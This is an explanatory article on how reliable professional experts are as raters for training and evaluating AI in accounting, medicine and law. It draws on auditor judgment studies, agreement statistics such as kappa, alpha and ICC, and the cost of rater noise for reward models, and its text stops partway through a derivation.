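# How reliable are professional experts as raters for training AI in specialized domains?

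## How expert judgments train AI, and how their reliability is measured

In AI development, expert rating means having qualified professionals judge an AI system's work. Companies that build AI for accounting, auditing, finance, medicine and law hire accountants, physicians and lawyers to do this, since a layperson usually cannot tell whether a bank reconciliation or a drug recommendation is right. Developers use these judgments to train systems, by rewarding the kinds of answers that experts favor, and to test finished systems. If raters contradict themselves or each other, a system trained on their ratings learns an inconsistent standard, and a test based on those ratings may rank the wrong system first.

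Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have given auditors sets of invented cases and measured how much they agree with each other, how stable their ratings are, and whether they can describe their reasoning. The same measurements apply to accountants who rate a chatbot's answers.

### From a judgment to a training signal

The simplest judgment an expert can give is a choice between two answers, called a preference comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used these comparisons to test AI on work from 44 occupations. One accounting task is to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. A human professional and an AI each produce one, and a second professional from the same occupation ranks the two without knowing which is which. A comparison took over an hour on average, which makes substitutes for human experts appealing. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses an AI judge,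 a language model that scores answers in place of a person, to grade the tour task. In a check on 32 comparisons, the judge's verdicts matched those of human experts 23 times.

To train an AI on such choices, developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out the usual method, the Bradley-Terry objective. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an expert prefers A is

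P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The model gives two answers with equal scores a 50% probability each of being chosen, and it gives an answer with a 2-point lead 88%. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. When one answer leads by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13 if the expert chose that answer and 2.13 if the expert rejected it.

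When experts disagree, the model learns a weaker preference. If seven in ten prefer A and three prefer B, the penalty is smallest when the model predicts a 70% chance that an expert prefers A, which corresponds to scoring A 0.85 higher than B. The data don't show whether the three dissenters were careless, had a different view of good accounting, or were right.

The developer then trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces this method to research on summarization and credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with demonstrating the now-standard version. Some newer methods learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grading model to imitate their professionals, but used it only for testing. It agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other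 on 71%.

Unlike a bare choice, which records no reasons, a rubric records which requirements an answer met, using a written list of criteria that a grader applies one at a time. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts wrote tasks with an average of 13.7 pass/fail criteria each, and an AI judge marks each criterion. One task, about costs that a law firm has advanced to its clients, has 24 criteria. One criterion requires the answer to identify certain contract attorney fees as wrongly expensed when the firm should have recorded them as an asset, and another requires it to put their total at $23,500.00. One model met 11 of the 24 criteria (45.8%) but missed the error around which the expert had built the task. The score hardly reflects that failure because all the criteria count equally.

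Other rubrics weight their criteria. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), the accounting treatment and the main account count for 25% each, and the amounts for 15%. Rubrics can also be used to train models as well as test them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted verdicts add up to the reward. An expert who writes a rubric never sees most of the answers it will score, so their judgment enters only once, when they choose the criteria and weights.

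The remaining use of expert judgment is the reference answer, which an expert writes in advance as the standard of correctness. *Crypto Accounting Bench* has a correct journal entry for each task, so a program can check an AI's accounts, amounts and currency against it without a judge. Auditing is less clear-cut. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), at least one licensed public accountant completed or reviewed each audit workpaper, and a senior auditor settled disagreements. The auditors spent more than 1,100 hours on the work, but the benchmark has no agreement statistic because they worked out much of their feedback in discussion. Users therefore see one answer per question and cannot tell how many competent auditors would have given it. Benchek and colleagues checked this for their own tasks by having independent experts solve 20 of them from scratch. The experts' answers differed from the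 reference on 3 of 276 criteria, all in one task. That is impressive, though the team had designed its tasks to have a single defensible answer.

In practice, developers mix the three. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for law with roughly 39,000 preference pairs. The pairs come from questions with authoritative reference answers, mostly judicial examination questions, so no lawyer had to compare the two answers in each pair.

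### Four properties of a rater

The word "reliable" covers at least four things, and a measurement of one says little about the rest.

- Consensus is how far different experts give the same cases the same ratings.
- Consistency is how far one expert gives the same case the same rating on another occasion. Other names for it are stability and test-retest reliability.
- Self-insight is how closely the weights that an expert reports match the weights that statistics recover from that expert's ratings.
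- Accuracy is how far ratings match an outcome or answer that someone established independently of the raters.

Imagine auditors who judge whether companies' payroll controls would stop a fraud. At one firm, they all become strict after a scandal in the news and lenient again six months later, and they attribute the change to the evidence. They agree with each other but contradict their own earlier ratings, and the news has no bearing on which company suffers a fraud. An auditor at another firm unknowingly scores thick files above thin ones, while sincerely reporting that only the controls matter. This auditor is perfectly consistent, but disagrees with colleagues and is wrong about where the frauds occur. A third auditor can describe her own priorities exactly, but she applies them very inconsistently, no other auditor shares them, and they are the wrong priorities.

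Accuracy is harder to separate from the other measures. A rater who gives one case two different ratings is wrong at least once, so inconsistency limits accuracy, and two raters who were always right would always agree. But an imperfect rater can be relatively accurate without doing well on the other measures. For example, if an auditor's ratings scatter around the truth while every colleague is too lenient, that auditor may be the most accurate of the group despite poor consensus, middling consistency and no idea which facts drove the ratings.

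Studies of AI output tend to measure consensus, if they measure any of the four. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counted 14 studies that used expert raters in medical question answering, and only four of those studies reported agreement figures. *CQA-EVAL* itself measured both agreement and consistency. Six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, and at the end each rated six early question-answer pairs again. Six pairs were too few for a statistically significant result.

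### Policy capturing

To measure self-insight, a researcher must find out what influences an expert's ratings without relying on the expert's account. The standard method is policy capturing. The researcher describes many cases using the same few pieces of information, called cues, varies their values from case to case, and then estimates from the ratings how much each cue influenced them. Robert Ashton used such a design with auditors in 1974.

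In an invented example, an auditor rates the controls of a payroll system from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Three yes/no cues describe the system: whether different people add employees and issue the pay, whether a supervisor approves the hours, and whether someone outside the payroll office reconciles the payroll bank account. The auditor rates all eight possible combinations of cues in random order and does so again a month later.

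| Duties separated | Hours approved | Account reconciled | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 4 | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 6 | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 8 | 8 |
| yes | yes | yes | 9 | 8 |

Because every combination appears once, the weight of a cue is the average rating when the answer is yes minus the average when it is no. For separated duties in the first round, that is (6 + 6 + 8 + 9)/4 − (2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 7.25 − 3.25 = 4. The same sum gives 2 for approved hours and 0.5 for reconciliation, so the auditor's captured policy is

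rating = 2 + 4 × (duties separated) + 2 × (hours approved) + 0.5 × (account reconciled).

With less tidy sets of cases, researchers estimate the weights by regression.

Now the researcher asks the auditor to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and the auditor answers 40, 30 and 30. The weights recovered from the auditor's ratings, on the same scale, are about 62, 31 and 8. The auditor lacks self-insight here, because they believe reconciliation matters nearly four times as much as it does in their ratings.

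The second round measures the auditor's consistency. Four of the eight ratings changed, each by one point. In the first round, those four differed from the formula by half a point, which could have meant that the auditor combines the cues by a more complicated rule. In the second round, they differed by half a point in the opposite direction, so inconsistency is the better explanation. An experiment that shows each case only once cannot distinguish between these explanations. Neither round measures accuracy, which would require real payroll systems and a record of which ones suffered fraud.

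### Statistics of agreement

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same label, divided by the number of items. Its weakness is that it includes luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between "adequate" and "inadequate" will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the share that chance would produce:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as in their actual ratings. With two labels, e is the product of the two raters' shares for the first label plus the product of their shares for the second. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. For example, the experts' 71% agreement in the *GDPval* comparisons would amount to a kappa of 0.42 if there had been no ties and each side had won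 equally often.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. The single-rater ICC measures the reliability of one expert's score, while the averaged ICC measures the reliability of a panel's mean score. The averaged ICC is normally higher because individual quirks partly cancel out. A panel can therefore have an excellent averaged ICC even if none of its members is reliable alone, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version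 it is.

Researchers attach customary labels to these numbers. For kappa, many follow a 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff recommended 0.80 for alpha, with 0.667 as the floor for tentative conclusions. A common guide for the ICC puts "good" at 0.75. These cutoffs are conventions, not derived from any theorem or cost calculation. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.651 among legal experts who assessed documents for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and calls it moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The same number would count as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

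### When almost everything gets the same label

Suppose two auditors each label 100 payroll systems. Both say "adequate" for 89 and both say "inadequate" for 1. Each also flags 5 systems that the other passes. They agree on 90 of 100. Each has used "adequate" 94 times, so

e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872

κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

Had the shared labels split evenly, 45 adequate and 45 inadequate, with the same ten disagreements, e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

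The low kappa is informative because the auditors agreed on only one of the 11 systems that either of them flagged. The 89 easy cases hardly matter to a developer who wants an AI to catch weak controls. But a kappa like this also depends on very few items, so small accidents can change it substantially.

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which two tax-law experts scored AI-written summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. They gave the same score for form 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. Their averages of 4.86 and 4.93 imply that one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, never on the same summary, and that every other score was a 5. Piccioli and colleagues prefer a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which is less sensitive to such lopsided scores and comes to 0.98. Their preference is reasonable, since the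 experts barely differed. But 0.98 is not evidence that the experts would agree on which summaries are bad, because neither scored any summary's form below 4.

The same expert ratings can look reliable or unreliable depending on which agreement coefficient is used. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether human reviewers' comments on research papers were correct. Over 568 comments, they agreed 84.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.12, which is "slight" by the customary labels, while a Gwet coefficient for the same ratings was 0.81, or "almost perfect". This problem goes away when the labels are balanced. In a study by Benchek and colleagues, three experts applied 1,687 rubric criteria, and the majority found 820 met and 867 unmet. Pairwise agreement was 92.8%, and a version of kappa for several raters was 0.857.

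For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a South African team had specialists assess 24 papers on whether a virus resembling a mouse tumor virus causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts from a pool of seven read each paper and answered 14 multiple-choice questions about it, for a total of 336 items. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 310 items (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34. The team argued that a single deviant answer has a large effect when there are so few raters per question, and it replaced alpha with scores of its own.

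That explanation seems incomplete. Agreement between at least two of three people is an easy standard to meet. Twelve of the questions had four options, one had three and one had two, so three people answering at random would meet it on about 66% of items. Lopsided answers raise that figure. If each person picked the same one of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, at least two would match by chance on 87% of items. The experts' answers probably were lopsided, because ten of the questions asked whether a paper supported or refuted one of ten criteria for a cancer-causing microbe, and the experts' totals seem to have run mostly from 0 to 4. The published quartiles also imply that any two experts agreed on between 64% and 81% of items, well below 92%.

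In one respect, the experts were less divided than alpha suggests. They reached opposite conclusions, one that a paper supported a criterion and another that the paper refuted it, on only 4 of the 336 items. Most of the three-way splits on the criteria were differences of interpretation, and the rest concerned sample size and whether findings applied to African populations.

The team used the statistic to test whether AI models answer as experts do. They added each model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement fell. It did not fall with GPT-5, and the team concluded that the model was indistinguishable from the experts. But the more the experts disagree with each other, the more a model's answers can differ from any one expert's and still pass this test.

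## The view that experts agree well enough: evidence from auditors

Benchmarks such as *FinancialAuditBench* give each question one agreed answer, which makes sense if other competent professionals would give much the same answer. People who hold this view think professional training produces a common standard and the remaining disagreements are small enough to tolerate. The best evidence comes from auditors who rated internal controls.

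Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its records, such as having one person prepare the payroll and another pay it. Auditors rate these controls because the stronger they are, the fewer individual transactions auditors need to check.

Two auditors who rate the same controls differently will therefore do different amounts of work. Buckless (1989), in *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, sets out the planning formula behind this:

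acceptable risk in detailed tests = target risk / (risk of an error getting past the controls × risk that broader checks miss it)

Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% overall risk of missing a serious error, and expects broader checks, such as comparisons with last year's figures, to miss half of all errors. If the auditor puts the risk of an error getting past the controls at 25%, the auditor can accept a 40% chance that the detailed tests will miss it. A colleague who puts the same risk at 50% can accept only a 20% chance, so has to test more.

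Nobody can easily say which of the two is right because, as Morton and Felix (1990) point out in *Assessing Control Risk*, these ratings have no clear link to an outcome anyone can observe later. When an audit ends in a lawsuit, the defense often relies on expert witnesses who testify that the auditor acted prudently, so researchers had a practical reason to measure consensus.

### Ashton's payroll experiment

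In *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, Ashton (1974) asked 63 auditors to rate the payroll controls of an invented company. They came from four accounting firms in Minneapolis and St. Paul, two of them large and national, one regional and one local. Most had two or three years' experience, and Ashton chose them by availability, not at random. Each auditor read some background and then 32 cases, which differed only in the answers to six yes/no questions. One question was whether internal auditors periodically audited the payroll, and two were about whether the company separated duties that the same person should not perform. The auditors rated each case from 1 (extremely weak) to 6 (adequate to strong), and took 30 to 40 minutes to rate all 32.

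Six yes/no cues allow 64 combinations. Ashton used 32 of them, chosen so that each cue was "yes" in half the cases and no two cues were correlated. That was enough to estimate the weight of each cue.

Ashton measured consensus by correlating each auditor's 32 ratings with those of every other auditor, 1,953 pairs in all. A correlation is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.70, and *Internal and External Auditors* (Haron, 1996) gives the range as 0.06 to 0.93. Auditors agreed with people at other firms about as well as with their own colleagues, so their standard probably didn't come from a particular firm's manual.

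The auditors later rated the same cases again, and their first and second ratings correlated at 0.81 on average. Buckless reports a gap of six to 13 weeks between the two sessions, while Haron reports two weeks. The longer gap would make the result more impressive, since few people could remember 32 ratings for that long.

The consensus figure looks better in light of this consistency figure, because people whose own ratings shift between sessions can't be expected to match a colleague's perfectly. A common statistical correction divides the correlation between raters by their reliability, which here gives 0.70 / 0.81 = 0.86. This estimates how closely two typical auditors would agree if both were perfectly consistent. By this estimate, about half of the shortfall from perfect agreement came from auditors' inconsistency with themselves, and the rest from real differences between them.

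Ashton also estimated how each auditor used the cues. Taken one at a time, the six cues explained just over 80% of the variation in an average auditor's ratings. Interactions between pairs of cues explained only another 6.4%. The auditors mostly added up the answers, so a "yes" to one question raised the rating by about the same amount whatever the other answers were. The two cues about separation of duties accounted for 51.4% of the variation, nearly two-thirds of what the six cues explained between them.

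### Replications

Robert Ashton and Paul Brown repeated the experiment in 1980 with 31 auditors from the "Big Eight", the largest accounting firms of the time. They added one cue about rotating staff between duties and another about background inquiries on new employees, bringing the total to eight. Each auditor rated 128 of the 256 possible combinations, then 32 repeats. Robert Hamilton and William Wright (1982) simplified the task. Their 78 auditors, who had a much broader range of experience, rated all 32 combinations of five cues. Three of the cues concerned separation of duties.

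| Study | Auditors | Cues | Different cases | Average consensus | Variation due to separation of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | 63 | 6 | 32 | 0.70 | 51.4% |
| Ashton and Brown | 31 | 8 | 128 | 0.67 | 50.9% |
| Hamilton and Wright | 78 | 5 | 32 | 0.69 to 0.77, depending on the firm | 75.4% |

The consensus figures are strikingly similar, given how much the number of cues and cases varied. Quadrupling the number of cases barely lowered agreement. More surprisingly, devoting most of the cues to a single principle didn't raise it much. Hamilton and Wright found clear differences between firms in how well their auditors agreed, so a firm's training may matter more than the 1974 results suggested. Consistency in the 1980 study was 0.91, about 0.10 higher than in the original. But the repeated cases came in the same packet as the first ones, so this is a weaker test of whether an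 auditor's standards last.

The results also extend beyond payroll. Buckless describes a 1985 study in which 14 auditors from one large firm judged controls over accounts payable (the money a company owes its suppliers), with a consensus of 0.68. According to Haron, 60 auditors in New Zealand rated controls in five areas, including inventories and investments, and agreed about as well as the Americans had.

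Haron's own study tested whether two branches of the profession share the standard. External auditors work for independent firms, while internal auditors are employees of the organization whose controls they review. Haron recruited 64 of each in Britain and matched them in pairs by experience, education and seniority. They rated payroll systems, each described by eight yes/no cues, by marking a line from "extremely weak" to "extremely strong". Six cases were the same for everyone. Each pair also received a case of its own, which both auditors rated twice.

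Consensus on the six common cases was 0.82 among external auditors and 0.81 among internal auditors, and the two groups' average ratings did not differ significantly. Auditors' consistency with themselves was lower, at 0.77 and 0.73 respectively, but the two measures are not comparable. The six common cases ranged from a system with two controls in place to one with all eight, so their rough order was fairly obvious, while the consistency figures rest on a single repeated case per auditor.

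American studies had found less agreement between internal and external auditors. Haron suspects that the British groups had more similar qualifications and backgrounds. In the British sample, 21 of the 64 internal auditors had worked as external auditors. This would fit the idea that shared training produces agreement, though Haron did not test it directly.

### Why the auditors agreed

Education, licensing and professional standards are meant to give auditors a common way of working. Morton and Felix borrow a distinction from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn between agreement "in principle" and agreement "in fact". Auditors agree in principle if they share an understanding of what evidence to collect, how to weigh it and what the rating is for, and in fact if they give the same rating. Standards are meant to produce agreement in principle, which should lead to agreement in fact.

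Auditors' common training on payroll controls includes one principle that dominates the textbooks, the separation of duties. A clerk who prepares the payroll, pays the staff and reconciles the bank account can invent an employee, collect the wages and hide the evidence. If different people do these jobs, two of them would have to conspire. Auditors are likely to remember this principle, which probably explains why the same cues ranked highest in study after study.

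Beyond that principle, the auditors agreed much less. Buckless reports that in Ashton's experiment, each of the six cues was the most important to at least one auditor and the least important to at least one other. Hall, Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found that two personality traits, dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity, affected Australian auditors' payroll ratings.

These differences are compatible with a high correlation. Imagine two perfectly consistent auditors who both give 4 points to each of the two separation cues. For the other four cues, one gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the other gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the exact reverse. In a balanced set of cases, the correlation between their ratings is the sum of the products of their weights, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

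r = (4×4 + 4×4 + 3×0 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×3) / √(46 × 46) = 36 / 46 = 0.78

So two people who completely disagree about the relative importance of four of the six cues would still agree more closely than Ashton's average pair.

The format of the cases also made agreement easier. A "yes" was always favorable, so even a rater who only counted the yeses would have agreed fairly well with everyone else. In another experiment that Haron describes, auditing students gave the separation cues less weight than practicing auditors did, yet the students' consensus was still 0.66.

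Haron's auditors agreed far less about individual controls than about whole systems. Their consensus on whole systems was above 0.80, but when they rated how well each of the eight controls would prevent or detect serious errors, it fell to 0.07 among external auditors and 0.03 among internal auditors. When they rated how far each control served each of five objectives, such as making sure that the records are complete, consensus was 0.32 and 0.22, respectively. Part of the fall is statistical, because eight sensible controls differ less from each other than a system with two controls differs from a system with eight. When the real differences are small, personal quirks make up more of the variation. Still, the auditors had almost no common view of which controls were most effective.

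### From payroll cases to AI ratings

It seems that AI developers can simply hire qualified people, give them clear instructions and trust their labels. Ashton's auditors needed only a brief oral introduction. If professionals already share a standard, paying three of them to rate the same answer mostly wastes money that would be better spent on having each rate a different one.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a consensus of 0.70 means that two raters would put a random pair of cases in the same order about 75% of the time (the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π). That is close to the experts' 71% in the *GDPval* comparisons. The tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that AI developers are getting roughly the level of agreement that auditing researchers described as high. Even so, two auditors would disagree about which system is better in one pair out of four.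 A developer with thousands of comparisons can probably tolerate that, but someone relying on one expert's verdict about one answer probably can't.

Correlations also don't measure differences in leniency. If one auditor rates four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same system the same rating. This difference doesn't affect preference comparisons, since both auditors would pick the same winner every time. But if the developer sets a pass mark of 4, the first auditor passes one system and the second passes three. The auditing results therefore support using experts' preferences more strongly than they support using experts' absolute scores.

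Clear instructions may be harder to write than this view assumes. Morton and Felix examined a US auditing standard that took effect in 1990 and told auditors how to assess control risk, the risk that a company's controls fail to stop a serious error. Auditors could set this risk at the maximum either because the controls looked weak or because testing them would be inefficient, even if they looked strong. Two auditors could therefore give the same rating while holding opposite beliefs about the controls. In a small experiment, Morton and Felix had practicing auditors follow a procedure based on either the new standard or the old one. The procedure seemed to affect the ratings, but neither version clearly produced more consensus. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but it doesn't support the hope that official guidance is enough to make auditors agree.

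The main objection to the optimistic view is that paper cases remove the hardest parts of the work. Bonner (1990) divides a judgment into selecting the cues, measuring them, and weighting and combining them. Ashton's cases supplied six true answers, which left the auditor only the weighting and combining. On a real audit, the auditor has to find out which controls exist and whether the staff apply them. Buckless lists the ways to do this: inspecting documents for a clerk's initials, questioning employees, watching them work, repeating the procedure, or scanning records for obvious errors. Two auditors with exactly the same standard could still reach different ratings because only one noticed that the initials were missing.

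An accountant who rates a chatbot's bank reconciliation faces the same difficulty. The accountant has to find an error, which the chatbot will not have marked with a "no", before judging how serious it is.

In 1979, Philip Reckers and Martin Taylor tested auditors on more realistic written cases. As Haron recounts, they gave 30 auditors a 36-question form from an actual accounting firm instead of six questions. The auditors averaged seven and a half years' experience and needed an hour or more for five cases. Consensus was 0.155. By the same conversion as before, two of these auditors would order a pair of cases the same way about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The result probably exaggerates how much auditors disagree, because none of the five cases was extreme, and sets without extreme cases tend to produce low correlations. But answers from a capable AI may rarely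 be extreme either. Agreement was also low, at 0.37, when Edward Joyce asked auditors in 1976 to plan hours of work instead of rating controls.

A more realistic task can increase agreement. Buckless thought it artificial to ask for one rating of a whole system or account, since in practice auditors ask whether particular errors could get through. In his experiment, audit managers agreed more when they assessed the risk for a specific audit objective than for an entire account. The task was still not fully realistic, because the managers received the facts of each case in writing.

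## The view that expert disagreement is error that averaging removes

Some people see disagreements like those among Ashton's auditors mainly as error. On this view, professionals share a standard but apply it unevenly because they get tired, skip a line or feel strict that day. Their opinions on the same payroll system differ for much the same reason that repeated measurements of a table do, and the remedy is to collect more opinions and average them.

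In its simplest form, the view treats every rating as a sum:

rating = value under the shared standard + random error

Errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and each rater's error is independent of the others'. Averaging k ratings therefore preserves the shared value and reduces the variance of the error to 1/k of that for one rating. Fitting a statistical model to many ratings has a similar effect, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A developer whose experts agree poorly has to buy more ratings, but ends up with the same standard.

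### How much of the disagreement is inconsistency

In Ashton's 1974 experiment, auditors' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their own ratings from another day and 0.70 with other auditors' ratings. Random error alone would make these correlations equal, so there must be another source of disagreement, such as a lasting personal leaning toward certain controls. An auditor's leaning affects both of their own ratings but not a colleague's, so 70% of the variation in ratings comes from the shared standard, 11% (81 − 70) from personal leanings, and the remaining 19% from random error.

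The correction for unreliability removes that 19% by dividing the auditors' consensus of 0.70 by their consistency of 0.81, which gives 0.86. When two raters differ in consistency, the divisor is the square root of the product of their consistency figures.

This correction works only if errors are independent from one session to the next. Auditors who remember their earlier ratings will repeat their earlier errors, which makes consistency look too high and the correction too small. Auditors who change their minds for a good reason between sessions make consistency look too low and the correction too large, because the correction treats the change as random error. Both figures must also come from the same kind of cases. In Haron's study they didn't, and the same division gives 0.82 / 0.77 = 1.06 for external auditors, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

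The answer also depends heavily on how long researchers wait before having experts rate the same cases again. Ashton and Brown's replication found a consensus of 0.67 and a consistency of 0.91. By the same arithmetic, personal leanings account for 24% of the variation and random error for only 9%, so most of the disagreement looks real. But all the repeats were in the same packet, so if an auditor was in a strict mood all afternoon, that would have counted as part of their standard. The 1974 figures are probably the better guide for rating projects that run for weeks.

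Robert Ashton (2000) later reviewed research on professionals' consistency, including only studies whose experimental task resembled the participants' everyday work. He found such studies in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business. Average consistency varied by area and by whether professionals repeated their judgments in the same session or days or months later. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites the review's averages as 0.73 for medicine and 0.78 across professions. The auditors' 0.81 is therefore fairly typical, and about a fifth of the variation in a professional's ratings is usually noise. These averages are rough, though, because the studies varied greatly in design and quality, and Ashton called the state of knowledge "quite meager".

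### Raters who judge AI answers twice

Few studies of AI output have experts rate the same item twice. When Bologna and colleagues had six physicians re-rate six answers each, the physicians gave the same verdict on correctness in 35 of 36 repeated ratings (97%), on relevance in 31 (86%), and on whether the answer disclosed risks in only 17 (47%). The scale had three points, so random ratings would match about a third of the time. The physicians also agreed with each other least about risk disclosure, as we would expect if inconsistency causes disagreement. To judge risk disclosure, a physician has to think of what an answer left out, and may well think of different things on different days.

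In one dental study, a rater agreed with their own earlier scores no better than with another rater's. For *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), a consultant orthodontist scored 60 chatbot answers about jaw surgery and rescored 20 of them four weeks later. Kappa between the two occasions was 0.69 for accuracy, 0.80 for trustworthiness and 0.75 for overall quality. Between the orthodontist and a second rater, it was 0.81, 0.74 and 0.73 on the same measures. Purely random error would produce this pattern. However, three of the 60 answers were refusals, which the raters scored by a fixed rule, and 20 answers are too few to detect a modest difference.

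The pattern was different in *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, where two reviewers assessed chatbots' advice on pain that spreads from the lower back into the leg. For five of the six chatbots, each reviewer agreed more closely with their own earlier ratings (kappas of 0.70 to 1.0) than with the other reviewer's (0.54 to 0.85). This may reflect a real difference in standards, but each chatbot answered only nine questions, and the margins of error are larger than most of the gaps.

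Laypeople's preferences seem less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked before, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their model only on the clear preferences.

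Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two public datasets of ratings by ordinary people. In one, raters scored 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Averaging such scores would be harmless if they scattered around a stable opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have one. They argue that averaging works when raters understand the question the same way, hold stable views on it, and use a rating form that doesn't distort those views.

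They also found that less consistent raters can differ systematically from more consistent ones. In the other dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters of the same kind would not cancel out this bias. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whether a prompt is harmful is also a more open question than whether a bank reconciliation balances, so professionals' errors may be closer to random.

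Developers could find out by repeating some items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes a scheme in which annotators see some comparisons twice and an employer judges them by how often they give the same answer both times. If careful annotators rarely contradict themselves, this can work better than checking their answers against an expert's. Repeating items would not catch a rater who consistently applies the wrong standard.

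### How many raters a panel needs

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. Researchers use the correlation between two raters or the single-rater ICC for r. Of the variation in one rater's ratings, a proportion r is shared with other raters and 1 − r is not. Averaging k ratings reduces the unshared part to (1 − r)/k, so the shared proportion of the average's variation is r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula. A panel needs at least 4(1 − r)/r raters to reach a reliability of 0.80.

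In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians, each with more than ten years' experience, rated 288 answers, half by a chatbot and half by clinicians, without knowing which were which. Three clinicians rated each answer. The ICC for overall quality was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of three.

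| What the experts rated | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll controls, six yes/no cues (Ashton) | 0.70 | 2 |
| Planned hours of audit work (Joyce) | 0.37 | 7 |
| Answers about diabetes | 0.27 | 11 |
| Controls on a 36-question form (Reckers and Taylor) | 0.155 | 22 |

The returns also diminish. The diabetes panel would need 11 raters to reach 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90.

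Even 11 raters may be too few for some purposes. The single-rater ICC was 0.15 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians', so some of the agreement in the full set must have come from the difference between the two groups. Ranking the chatbot's answers against each other with a reliability of 0.80 would take 22 raters, twice as many as the full set requires. A panel large enough to tell whether a chatbot beats doctors may therefore be too small to tell which of two versions of the chatbot is better.

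The formula doesn't guarantee accuracy either. As a panel grows, its average approaches the average rating that all such raters would give. That average still includes any mistake they all make, and it is a compromise if they hold different standards.

### What random errors cost in training

Random errors make each comparison less informative to a reward model, and it's possible to work out roughly by how much.

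Suppose one answer in every pair is clearly better by the shared standard, and each expert independently picks the wrong one with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − p)² + p². Rearranging gives (1 − 2p)² = 2A − 1.

Now take some feature that experts value, such as citing the right accounting rule. Count +1 whenever an expert chooses the answer with the feature and −1 whenever the expert rejects it, and call the average s when nobody makes errors. Each error turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse, so with errors the average shrinks to (1 − 2p)·s. The scatter of individual votes stays about the same if any one feature has only a small effect on the choice. Since the uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of votes, detecting the smaller effect equally clearly takes

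1 / (1 − 2p)² = 1 / (2A − 1)

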